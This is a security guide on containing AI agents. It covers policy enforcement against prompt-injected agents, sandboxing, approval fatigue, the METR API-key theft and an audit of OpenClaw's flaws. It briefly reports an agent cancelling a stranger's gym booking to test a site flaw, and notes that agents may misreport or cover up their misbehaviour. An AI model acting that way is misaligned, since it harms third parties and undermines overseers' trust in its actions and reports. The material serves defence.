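| Sapien | AgentDojo, model already hijacked | 100% | 4.8–6.8%, depending on the model | 1 to 5 of 97 tasks |
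| Sapien | Toolathlon, model already hijacked | 100% | 35.4% | Success rate within 4% of the rate without it |

Progent's 1.0 percent is low partly because the model ignored some attacks. Sapien gets no help from the model, so its higher figures don't show that it is worse. The Toolathlon figure is the most sobering in the table. That benchmark has longer tasks, and the researchers chose goals that an attacker could reach with the tools the task needs anyway. Sapien left about a third of those goals possible, compared with about two thirds for a simple list of permitted tools.

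These percentages also mean something different from a model's failure rate. An attacker can keep trying against a model that resists 99 percent of attempts, but sending more emails doesn't help if a fixed rule makes the goal impossible. Sapien's remaining 5 percent or so on AgentDojo are mostly particular goals that its policies can't exclude, and an attacker who picks one of those may need only one email.

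Most of them depend on content. In one Toolathlon task, the agent must write a file summarising interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a "strong hire". The policy permits writing the file because the task requires it, just as the assistant's policy permits the letter about the refund. Sapien can use a model to check whether the text is faithful to its source, but the test assumes that the attacker fools that model too.

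Sapien also makes tasks slower. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy takes time. The delay would hardly matter for the assistant's letters, but it would annoy someone waiting for a quick answer.

The more ordinary gateway in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) also did fairly well. It blocked 523 of the 588 AgentDojo attacks that the researchers could judge, and allowed every necessary call in 91 of 97 tasks. The researchers replayed the benchmark's expected calls instead of running a live agent, so we don't know how many tasks an agent would have finished.

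### Containing what gets through

Rules about arguments work best for tools that do one thing. Tiffany and colleagues point out that no simple rule can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The assistant's `run_tests` has this problem because the tests can run any code in the repository and in outside libraries, so the owner has to limit what that code can reach.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
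| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate machine or container | The code reading or changing files elsewhere on the server | Damage inside the container, and escapes through flaws in the container software |
| Outgoing connections only to listed addresses | Sending data to an attacker's server, or downloading more malware from it | Sending data through a listed service |
| No inherited credentials | The code copying a key from its environment | Use of a broker that the container can reach |
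| Reversible changes | Permanent loss after a bad edit or deletion | Disclosure, and messages that have already gone out |

A separate machine isolates tests better than a container, because a container shares the core of the operating system with its host. A container is still much safer than running tests under the assistant's own account, if the owner sets it up carefully. It should contain a copy of the repository and nothing else from the server. It should also have no access to Docker's control socket, because code inside the container could use the socket to start new containers with access to the whole machine.

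Without the network limit, a test script could upload the source code to any web address, regardless of the policy on email. Once the libraries are installed, the list of permitted addresses for tests can often be empty. If the list includes the code host, the code might still leak through a public repository there, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

Starting the container with an empty environment keeps out the keys that programs normally inherit. On a rented cloud server, the owner should also block the provider's metadata address, which can issue credentials to programs on that machine. The test container doesn't need access to the broker either.

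To keep its actions reversible, the assistant can work on a separate branch of the code, move files to a trash folder instead of deleting them, and hold outgoing mail in a queue for ten minutes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend having a way to roll the agent itself back to a version known to behave well. They also recommend giving agents no write access to their logs, so that an agent can't erase the record of a mistake.

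The owner can test the container with a harmless script that tries to open a file outside it, connect to an unlisted address and print its environment variables. The first two attempts should fail, and the printed variables should contain no credentials.

### Asking a person

Some actions are useful enough to allow but serious enough that a person should approve them first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to sort actions by impact, likelihood of error and reversibility, and to require approval where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, they advise holding requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. OpenAI's list of consequential actions includes changing live systems, moving sensitive data and making significant financial commitments. The company's assistant would need approval to send mail to new addresses, issue larger refunds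 or make any change to the finished product. It could read one customer's letters and run tests in the container without approval.

Whoever approves an action has to see what it will do. OpenAI says reviewers need the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A better question than "Allow send_mail?" would be "Send the source code of 'shop' to an address that has never written to us? You can't undo this." The enforcement point should build the question from the call's actual arguments, because a manipulated model could describe the call misleadingly. The approval should cover only that exact call.

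*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, they had approved a request that gave too little information, such as a command to run a script whose contents they couldn't see. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often an approval prompt prevented damage.

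People also seem to check less carefully with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, covering 11,429 reviews in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments per review on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews and their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

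Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits habit somewhat better than justified trust. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so they can't rule out that the agents' code got better and that approving more of it was reasonable. Reviewing code is slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt, so habit may well be stronger with prompts.

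Suppose the assistant makes 300 calls a day. At 10 seconds each, approving them all would take 50 minutes, and the owner would soon stop reading them. If the policy decides all but six, the owner can spend a minute on each and finish in six minutes. Sapien further reduces interruptions by returning refusals to the agent, which can then try another way. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84 percent of blocked calls within one retry.

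In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about whether to let an agent take an action. Their answers depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. Designers make this mistake when they show an "always allow" button after the tenth approval.

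Watching the agent is an alternative to approving each step. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching may be sensible for a programmer at a desk, but it doesn't work for an assistant that answers mail at night, when nobody is watching.

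### The labour of writing rules

The assistant's policy is short because the company is small and the assistant has few tools. A large company might need rules for hundreds of tools and have to update them whenever a tool or job changes. CaMeL's developers list the need to write and maintain policies among its main limitations. Willison, who is enthusiastic about CaMeL, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system after two decades in application security.

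Users may not write good rules even when they have the time. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model. This weakens the case for having every owner write a policy, and is a reason for frameworks to come with strict policies that owners can adjust. It doesn't show that approving each action works well, because people had explicitly approved most of the overreach in the experiment.

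Having a model write the rules saves labour but introduces mistakes. One of Sapien's policies looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury", so it blocked a legitimate step. Policies that permit too much are harder to notice because they don't interrupt anyone's work. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies them before the agent runs. Verification can catch some faulty rules, but not missing ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that when people write Progent's policies by hand, its firm guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete.

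Vague orders are another difficulty. If someone tells an agent to "handle my inbox", Sapien has to permit almost anything a person might do with an inbox. The assistant's policy partly avoids this by treating each customer's message as a separate task with its own recipient. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful, since it can't introduce two customers to each other or forward a complaint to a supplier without asking.

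A letter can satisfy every rule and still promise a refund nobody approved. The owner can read each draft before it goes out, or check the letters after they're sent, which requires a reliable record of what the assistant did.

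## Noticing misuse and cutting off access

A record of what the assistant did can also show that somebody else is using its credentials. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and dangers of AI models, had no record that made such misuse obvious. In March 2026 an outsider used one of METR's API keys for three weeks before anyone there noticed.

### The METR incident

METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers ran agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet, behind a Google login. An AI model had written most of the dashboard's code ("vibe-coding"). The code failed open, so the login silently stopped working and for several days anyone could use the dashboard.

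METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard in certificate transparency lists. These are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, so a new site's name usually appears there. The attacker probably looked for names that suggested agents or language models. Once in, the attacker asked an agent for its model API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to log in directly. As a result, the misuse lasted for weeks, although the dashboard was open for only days.

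The attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credit. METR didn't have to pay for it because the model's developer, which METR doesn't name, had donated the credit. A company with an ordinary account might have had to pay.

The stolen key worked only for models that were already public. METR keeps separate credentials for unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and models' hidden reasoning, and it restricts access to AI companies' confidential information. The researcher had none of this access, and METR believes the attacker didn't get any either. An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's findings. Keeping the sensitive credentials away from this researcher probably limited the damage more than anything else METR did.

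### Why nobody noticed

Heavy model use is normal at METR because it runs large evaluations. Its staff were also used to strange rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, from testing models before release. The internal usage dashboard didn't show all users when requests were hitting rate limits. Because the credit was free, METR received no bill and spending had no natural limit. At the time, METR couldn't set a limit on keys like this one.

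The Hacker News' *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (2026), a sponsored article for the training organisation SANS, treats the incident as a failure of visibility. It argues that companies should list their agents before enforcing rules on them, and suggests using AI bills and newly issued API keys to find unlisted agents. With an inventory, METR might have known that its key was on a personal server. But the recommended order is too strict, since an owner who knows about one open dashboard can close it before listing everything else.

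Misuse should be easier to spot in a small company with steady habits. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a Mexican company that normally spent about $180 a month, or $6 a day. After someone compromised its key, it was billed about $82,314 for roughly two days. If the thief spent at an even rate, that was about $29 a minute, so an alert set at $60, ten times the normal daily amount, would have gone off after about two minutes, plus any delay in the usage data.

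Such thefts have become a business, according to Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report by Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one reseller from the report that offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month, while a victim company incurred almost $1 million in costs. In several cases, the attackers turned on model services that the victim had never used. An alert on the assistant's usual model API wouldn't catch this, so the owner also needs alerts for newly activated services and newly created keys.

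A decoy credential, or canary, can trigger an alert without measuring volume. It is a key that looks real but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy Amazon keys on servers set up to attract attackers. A thief took seventeen sets of keys from one of these servers and tried them on Amazon's model service within ten seconds, which set off the alarm. The thief's script also looked for coding agents' configuration files, so the company could put a decoy in one of those. A decoy might not have helped METR, whose attacker asked the agent for the real key.

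### Breaking the chain

Different controls could have interrupted the METR incident at different points:

| What happened | Control that would have interrupted it | What the control leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher put a METR key on a personal server | A ban on company keys on personal machines, backed by keys that work only from company addresses | The same faulty dashboard on a company server |
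| The dashboard stopped requiring a login | A program that refuses to start without a login, and regular tests from outside | A thief with a valid login |
| The attacker found the dashboard | A private network or SSH tunnel instead of a public address | Anyone already on the network |
| An agent revealed the API key | A credential broker, so that the agent has no key to reveal | Paid requests that the attacker orders through the dashboard |
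| The attacker added an SSH key | A separate account for the agents that can't change who may log in | Access the attacker gains some other way |
| The API key kept working | A short lifetime or a spending cap | Whatever the thief spends before the key expires or reaches the cap |
| Nobody recognised the extra use | An alert that compares each key's use with planned work | Spending until somebody responds |

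The login was the easiest of these to get right, and doing so would have stopped everything that followed. The others matter because logins fail, and some of them depend on each other. For example, if METR had restricted the key to that server's address, a copy wouldn't have worked elsewhere, but the attacker could still have logged in with the new SSH key and sent requests from the server itself.

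METR has since tightened its rules on using company credentials and data on outside devices, and it now reviews the security of applications that researchers want to make public. It has added spending alerts to keys where possible, made credentials expire sooner, and started monitoring for unusual use of API keys. It also worked to remove false alarms, which matters because people who see them every day stop investigating them.

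Outsiders may notice a problem before the owner does. In May 2026 METR received a tip that other attackers were targeting it, and an independent researcher reported a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug. Even a small company should publish an address for such reports and monitor it.

### What a cap or an alert would have saved

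Spread over 21 days, $600,000 comes to about $28,600 a day. The last three rows of this table are illustrations, not estimates of what METR could have achieved:

| Case | Calculation | Credit used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The incident | 21 days × $28,571 | $600,000 |
| A cap of $1,000 a day, and nobody notices | 21 days × $1,000 | $21,000 |
| No cap, but somebody revokes the key one day after the misuse starts | 1 day × $28,571 | $28,600 |
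| The cap and the alert together | 1 day × $1,000 | $1,000 |

These estimates assume that the thief spends at an even rate, that the cap counts donated credit and takes effect at once, and that the thief uses the full cap every day. They also exclude METR's own use of the key.

The cap and the alert save similar amounts here, but the cap protects against rapid spending, while the alert protects against theft that goes on for a long time. If there is only a cap, the loss keeps growing and after 29 days exceeds the loss with the alert alone. An alert without a cap still lets a thief spend a lot on the first day. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's finding that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a single day. At that rate, the alert alone would still allow a loss of $100,000, while the cap would hold it to $1,000.

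A spending cap can also interrupt legitimate work. An organisation like METR may well need more than $1,000 a day for an evaluation, so a cap works better on one researcher's key than on a shared account.

Real caps are less exact than the one in the table. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap that covers one service in one project. Google Cloud sends emails at 50, 80 and 100 percent of the budget, then pauses new requests. It calculates spending from list prices and ignores credits, so usage covered by free credit would still count towards the cap. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, the caps on its Gemini models have a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything spent in that time.

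Suppose the company's $500 monthly limit has the same delay. A thief spending $100,000 a day would reach the limit in about seven minutes and spend roughly another $690 before it took effect. The company would lose about $1,200, which is more than it planned for but bearable.

Google's cap lifts automatically at the start of the next month, so a stolen key that nobody has revoked would start working again. Anyone with the right billing permissions can also lift it earlier. The assistant's credentials should not include those permissions, or a manipulated assistant could remove its own limit. A prepaid balance with automatic top-ups turned off is a simple alternative.

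### What to record

An audit record should let the owner trace an action to a person, an agent, a task and a credential. For one of the assistant's letters, it might look like this:

```
time         2026-12-03 02:14:09 UTC
person       owner, under the standing order "answer customers"
agent        assistant, version 14
task         4182, message from customer 311
credential   mailbox token 07, expires 02:25
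action       send_mail to customer 311, text 9f3c, no files
decision     allowed by the mail rule, policy version 31
result       accepted by the mail service as message 88213
```

The owner was asleep at 02:14, so the record identifies the standing order that started the work. The policy version matters because the rule may have changed by the time someone investigates. If the letter promises an unapproved refund, the owner can use the task number to find the message that prompted it and every other action in the same task. The log should also include blocked calls, because a series of refusals may be the earliest sign that someone is manipulating the assistant.

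The framework, the enforcement point and the broker should fill in these fields, because a manipulated model could enter a false task or reason. They also need to pass the task number along so that the owner can match records from different programs.

The records are more useful if the owner has written down what the agent is supposed to do. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the security company Orchid, recommends listing each agent's owner and purpose, its tools, its credentials, what it can actually do with them, and how it behaves in operation. The owner can then compare the agent's behaviour with its approved purpose.

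The agent must not write the only log, because an attacker who controls the agent may make it omit the attack or record it as routine work. An agent can also misreport its own mistakes. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical security infrastructure, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. At the small company, the broker can send its records to a separate machine or account where the assistant can't read, change or delete them.

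Even an honest agent can't record what a thief does with a copied key on another machine. The owner can detect that use by comparing the broker's count of requests with the provider's independent count. If only the broker should be using the model API key, the two should roughly match. If the broker recorded 300 requests yesterday and the provider counted 60,000, somebody else is almost certainly using the key. This check works even where heavy use is normal, as it was at METR, because it looks for a mismatch between the counts rather than an unusual total.

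### Keeping secrets out of the log

A log that includes complete requests will soon contain bearer tokens and become a store of plaintext credentials. The safest approach is to record only chosen fields, because a program that records everything and then searches for secrets will miss those with an unfamiliar format.

The log should identify a credential by the name or number its issuer gave it, as in the example. If the credential has neither, the broker can record a keyed hash, which is a fingerprint calculated from the credential and a separate secret key. The same credential always produces the same fingerprint, but someone who reads the log can't recover the credential from it. An ordinary hash is less safe for passwords, because an attacker can hash likely passwords until one matches.

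The program has to remove secrets from log records and error messages before writing them, since backups may copy the log within minutes.

Letters and other long texts are harder to log safely, because the owner needs them to discover a false promise, but a customer may have included a password. It's better to store these texts separately, with a shorter retention period and fewer readers, and put only a reference such as "text 9f3c" in the main log. To check for leaked credentials, the owner can cause a few errors, then search the logs and backups for the made-up token used to test the broker.

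### Cutting off access

Deleting a key from a file does not revoke it, because the service checks each request against its own records of valid keys and will still accept any other copy. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, a company that makes secret scanners, gathered leaked keys for Amazon's cloud from places like code repositories and container images. Of the credentials it tested, 88 percent still worked. Amazon puts a quarantine policy on keys it detects as leaked, but the policy still allows many damaging actions.

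If the company suspects that someone has misused the assistant, the owner should proceed in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** The owner does this from the hosting company's control panel and doesn't rely on the assistant to stop itself. Before wiping anything, the owner copies the server's disk, as METR did, because the copy may show what the intruder reached.
2. **Revoke the credential at the service that issued it.** Stopping the assistant has no effect on a thief with a copy, so this should follow within minutes.
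3. **End open sessions.** Some services check a password or key only at login, so an intruder who is already logged in may stay there after the owner revokes it. The owner should use the option to sign out all devices, cancel refresh tokens and close SSH connections. Some services accept a signed access token until it expires without asking the issuer, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.
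4. **Replace every credential the machine could read.** The owner should assume that the intruder took all of them, and should create the new ones on a different, clean machine.
5. **Look for access the intruder left behind.** This includes SSH keys, user accounts, API keys, scheduled programs, connected applications and rules that forward mail. It's safest to rebuild the server from a clean image, but that doesn't remove a forwarding rule at the mail service or a new key in the cloud account.
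6. **Test that the old credential no longer works.** The owner sends a harmless request with it and expects a 401, then confirms that the replacement works.

METR responded similarly. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk, replaced the credentials stored on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the AI company whose models the attacker had used. The provider can often see usage that the customer can't, so the small company should contact its provider early too.

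An intruder can get back in if a team replaces only some of its exposed credentials. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes an attack on Trivy, a security scanner that the company maintains. In late February, attackers stole a privileged token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used the access they still had to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' credentials. The team removed it within about three hours. On 22 March the attackers returned, published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

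According to the security company Mondoo, the team didn't revoke all the credentials at once in March, so the attacker could have used one that still worked to steal the replacements. The owner should therefore revoke all the old credentials before putting new ones on any system the old ones can open. The assistant will stop working for a while, but customers can wait a few hours for a reply.

The malicious version of Trivy also installed a program on developers' machines that kept running in the background and checked for new instructions. Someone who only replaced the stolen keys would have left that program in place, where it could steal the new ones.

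The final test may take longer than expected. For *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon, of the security company Aikido, deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. Across ten trials, the keys worked for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. The deletion reached Google's servers at different times, so one minute after deletion 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. A single refused request therefore doesn't show that a key has stopped working everywhere. At $100,000 a day, 23 minutes of access would cost about $1,600.

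Google told Aikido that it won't change how long deleted keys keep working, although its newer Gemini keys stopped working about a minute after deletion and its service account keys after about five seconds. Leon advises treating deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's use during that time. The owner should also try revoked tokens on the assistant's own control interface, because agent frameworks can have the same flaw. In OpenClaw, tokens still worked after users had revoked them.

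## Auditing a real agent framework: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant framework built around one trusted operator. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Willison (2026) traced its names through its Git history, from Warelay to Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw later that week. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history, with about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) by 26 August. A nonprofit foundation now runs it.

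OpenClaw is a good subject for an audit because its code, documentation and hundreds of its security advisories are public. The audit covers six questions: what listens for connections, who may call it, where credentials are stored, what they permit, who checks actions, and whether revocation works. OpenClaw's version numbers start with the year and month, so version 2026.4.15 dates from April 2026.

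### What listens

In January 2026, OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections only from its own machine by default, and the project recommended an SSH tunnel for remote use. Internet scanners could not detect instances set up this way, but thousands of owners did not follow the advice. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier.

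On 9 February, SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) covered a second count, by the security rating firm SecurityScorecard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* give different totals from that research, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives a much higher one. longform.social reports a later count by Censys. The largest figures come from public "watchboards", which AI Insight Log describes in *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* and fanweixiao describes in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*.

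| Date in 2026 | Count | Scanner | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | 21,639 instances | Censys | Censys |
| 9 February | 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February | 42,900 addresses | SecurityScorecard | HEAL Security |
| February | More than 135,000 instances | SecurityScorecard | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances* |
| 31 March | 63,070 live instances | Censys | longform.social |
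| Undated | 250,586 instances | A watchboard | AI Insight Log |
| Undated | 605,904 instances | A watchboard | fanweixiao |

The counts differ partly because they were taken at different times. When a project grows twentyfold in a week, a count is out of date within days. The scanners also count different things. One address can host several instances, and SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 per address. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any page that already had the new name. It can't detect instances behind services such as Cloudflare Tunnel, which give owners remote access without a public address. A watchboard that keeps old entries would continue to grow even if owners were taking their instances offline.

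Comparing figures from different scanners is risky for the same reasons. The longform.social article treats the change from 135,000 to 63,070 as a drop of 53 percent, but the larger number came from SecurityScorecard and the smaller one from Censys. Censys's own count almost tripled between January and March.

Headlines have reported tens of thousands of exposed OpenClaw assistants, but not all of them accept commands from anyone who can reach them. Censys found that most of the instances it saw still required a token. According to HackingPassion, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found over 1,800 control panels with the search engine Shodan. Eight were completely open, 47 had a working login, and the rest were somewhere in between.

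But an instance with a login can still have a flaw that lets attackers bypass it. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4 percent of the instances it observed as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine reports 63 percent. The lower figure matches HEAL Security's count of 15,200 vulnerable instances out of 42,900. The higher figure may reflect a broader definition of vulnerable or a different stage of the scan. Both are high enough that an owner shouldn't rely on the login alone.

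The default network setting was sound on an ordinary computer, so little needed fixing, and it is unchanged in late 2026. Container images are the exception. They listen on every network by default, and OpenClaw tells owners to require a login as well. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* adds that ports published by Docker can bypass the server's normal firewall rules, so an owner who blocks the port in the firewall should still scan the server from outside.

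### Who may call it

The best-known early flaw involved reverse proxies. In January 2026 the gateway gave special trust to connections from its own machine, on the theory that they came from the owner. Many owners had put a proxy such as nginx or Caddy on the same machine, often to give the control page a web address and encryption. A visit then went like this:

1. A stranger opened the web address and reached the proxy.
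2. The proxy opened its own connection to the gateway, from 127.0.0.1.
3. The gateway saw a local connection, so it could skip the login and automatically approve the stranger's device.

Proxies usually add a header with the visitor's real address. The gateway used this header only if the owner had listed the proxy as trusted, and the list was empty by default. It couldn't accept the header from everyone, because a stranger could write 127.0.0.1 in it.

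*fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, by orlyjamie and Steinberger, changed the gateway to treat a connection as not local if it carries a proxy header from an unlisted address. If the owner hasn't set up a login either, the gateway refuses the connection. A forged header can then only reduce the sender's privileges. The project's changelog places the fix directly after version 2026.1.24-2. The fix depends on the proxy adding a header, so a proxy that adds none could still make strangers look local.

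A related flaw turned up later in an optional mode where the proxy logs users in and passes their names to the gateway. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that owners with a proxy on the same machine had to list 127.0.0.1 as trusted. Any other program on that machine then also passed the address check and could claim to be any user. Since version 2026.5.18, the gateway refuses such a setup unless the owner explicitly allows it.

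By late 2026 the login itself was much better. OpenClaw requires a login by default, even for local connections, and the gateway refuses callers if no valid login method exists. The setup program generates a token, and the gateway won't start if the token is blank, is the word "undefined" or "null", or is an example copied from the documentation. Requests through a proxy on the same machine get a 403 if the owner hasn't configured that proxy, so a 403 counts as a pass when testing through it.

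The gateway is still more lenient with local connections. It automatically approves new devices that connect directly from the same machine, and it slows down repeated failed logins from there but never locks them out. A malicious program on that machine would still need the token, but it may be able to read it from a file.

### Where credentials lie

OpenClaw stored OAuth tokens, API keys and pairing credentials in unencrypted JSON files, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rated a critical problem in an early review. Another early reviewer, the security company Tenable, also found users' profiles and the agent's memories in plaintext.

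Running `openclaw security audit --fix` tightens the permissions on these files. It sets the main folder to 700, so only the owner's account can read, change or enter it, and the configuration and credential files to 600, so only that account can read or change them. File permissions don't stop an agent that runs under the owner's account from opening the files.

In early 2026 the project also added SecretRefs, which let the configuration refer to a secret instead of containing it. The secret can be in an environment variable, a separate file or a secret store, or another program can fetch it. The gateway loads the secrets into memory when it starts, and stops if one is missing. However, OpenClaw's *Secrets management* said, "Plaintext still works. Secret refs are optional." On 10 March 2026, OpenClaw also fixed a gap in its own login, so that the gateway fails closed when it can't find the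 token a reference points to.

Like the wrapper from Astrix, a reference keeps secrets out of configuration files but not necessarily out of the agent's reach.

The storage format has changed too. The August release moved the agent's sessions into a SQLite database (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). As of late 2026, OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists two kinds of SQLite database that hold credentials: one with the tokens for MCP servers, and one for each agent with its logins for model providers. A database is harder to read by accident than a JSON file, but SQLite doesn't encrypt anything by itself. The local secret store in version 2.0 isn't encrypted at rest either, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. OpenClaw tells owners to assume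 that anything in its main folder may contain secrets.

Transcripts have improved more clearly. In January an owner could turn off the filter that removes secrets from logs, although the audit command warned about it. The filter is now always on, and owners can add patterns for secrets it doesn't recognise.

GitLab describes a flaw (GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp) in the Mac app that exposed the gateway's own token and password. The app put both in the web address when it opened the control page, which then saved the token in localStorage, browser storage that scripts from the same site can read. Web addresses are also kept in browser histories, and people paste them into messages when they ask for help. According to the advisory, version 2026.3.7 fixes the flaw.

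GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), published on 2 February, describes how OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it and sent its stored token to that address without asking. One click on a malicious link gave an attacker the token. The attack worked even if the gateway listened only on the local machine, because the owner's browser could reach it. Owners who had followed the project's network advice were therefore also vulnerable.

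### What they permit

Someone who stole the token this way could switch off the sandbox, change the rules for tools and run commands on the owner's machine.

OpenClaw still describes its shared token as all-or-nothing operator access. A caller can use a header to ask for narrower permissions, but the gateway ignores the header if the caller used the shared token. It applies the header only in certain other login modes, such as the one in which a proxy identifies each user. Teams can also give members named roles with different rights, though OpenClaw calls these guardrails for collaboration, not a way to isolate people who don't trust each other.

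By default, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can also read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, and send them messages. Suppose a family uses one agent for a parent's work mail and another for a teenager's homework. An attacker who manipulates the homework agent through a web page can use it to search the work agent's conversations. An owner can restrict this access with one setting. The audit command reports the default only as information unless it detects signs that the users don't trust each other.

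There is no fixed version to install because the project regards these permissions as intended. The owner has to narrow them, either in the settings or by running a second gateway under a different account. Permissions on an outside service, such as a mailbox, depend on the token the owner got from that service, and OpenClaw can't narrow that token.

### Who checks actions

Unless the owner arranges otherwise, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host without approval. Version 2.0 came with its new sandbox for untrusted code turned off.

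Willison quotes a case from August 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was using an Australian gym's booking site. The agent discovered that the site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third. The gym's site had a serious flaw, but a rule outside the model could have limited the agent to its own user's bookings.

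According to OSV, OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 limited the gateway settings that an agent can change to a short list. The project has also introduced an optional "auto mode" for commands, in which OpenClaw first applies a written policy, a reviewer looks at low-risk commands the policy doesn't cover, and a person stays involved.

Approvals have limits even when they're on. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact command and tries to tie it to the files that the command names, but it can't track everything an interpreter may load. A script that the owner approved can still run code from another file that nobody looked at.

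Trail of Bits found similar gaps in an audit that the project described in September 2026. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical. In some, the software lost a limit on the agent's permissions partway through a multi-step request. In others, it checked one resource and then acted on a different one, or applied a rule to only some of the internal names for the same thing. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and the long-term release, 2026.7.33 LTS.

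### Whether revocation works

Before version 2026.4.15, a gateway token could stay valid after the owner replaced it (CVE-2026-43585). An owner who found the token in a chat transcript and replaced it would have thought the problem was solved, but anyone with the old token could still use it. This flaw is the most likely in the audit to mislead a careful owner, because replacing the token is the usual response to all the others.

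The Trail of Bits audit raised the same issue for tasks already running. An agent may spend hours on a task, and if the software checks permissions only at the start, the agent can keep working after the owner has withdrawn them. One lesson from the audit was that the software has to recheck permissions while the task runs.

As of late 2026, a new token takes effect without a restart only if the login method stays the same. The gateway has to restart if the owner switches from a token to a password or keeps the password in an environment variable. An owner could easily change the variable, forget to restart and leave the old password working. OpenClaw's instructions for replacing a credential include a check that the old one no longer works.

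### The developers' reply

Steinberger answered the criticism in a post on OpenClaw's blog. He argues that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, so sharing an agent with an untrusted person is outside its intended use. He also complains that many reports describe dangerous optional settings, or an agent simply running commands, as vulnerabilities.

Some numbers support his view. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026 the project received 1,309 security reports and closed 746 of them, or 57 percent, as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw, it closed 95. Some valid reports were also about unusual configurations. Cybersecurity Help's bulletin *SB2026050124* (2026) covers 31 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, including one that affected only owners who had added a particular program to the list of commands considered safe.

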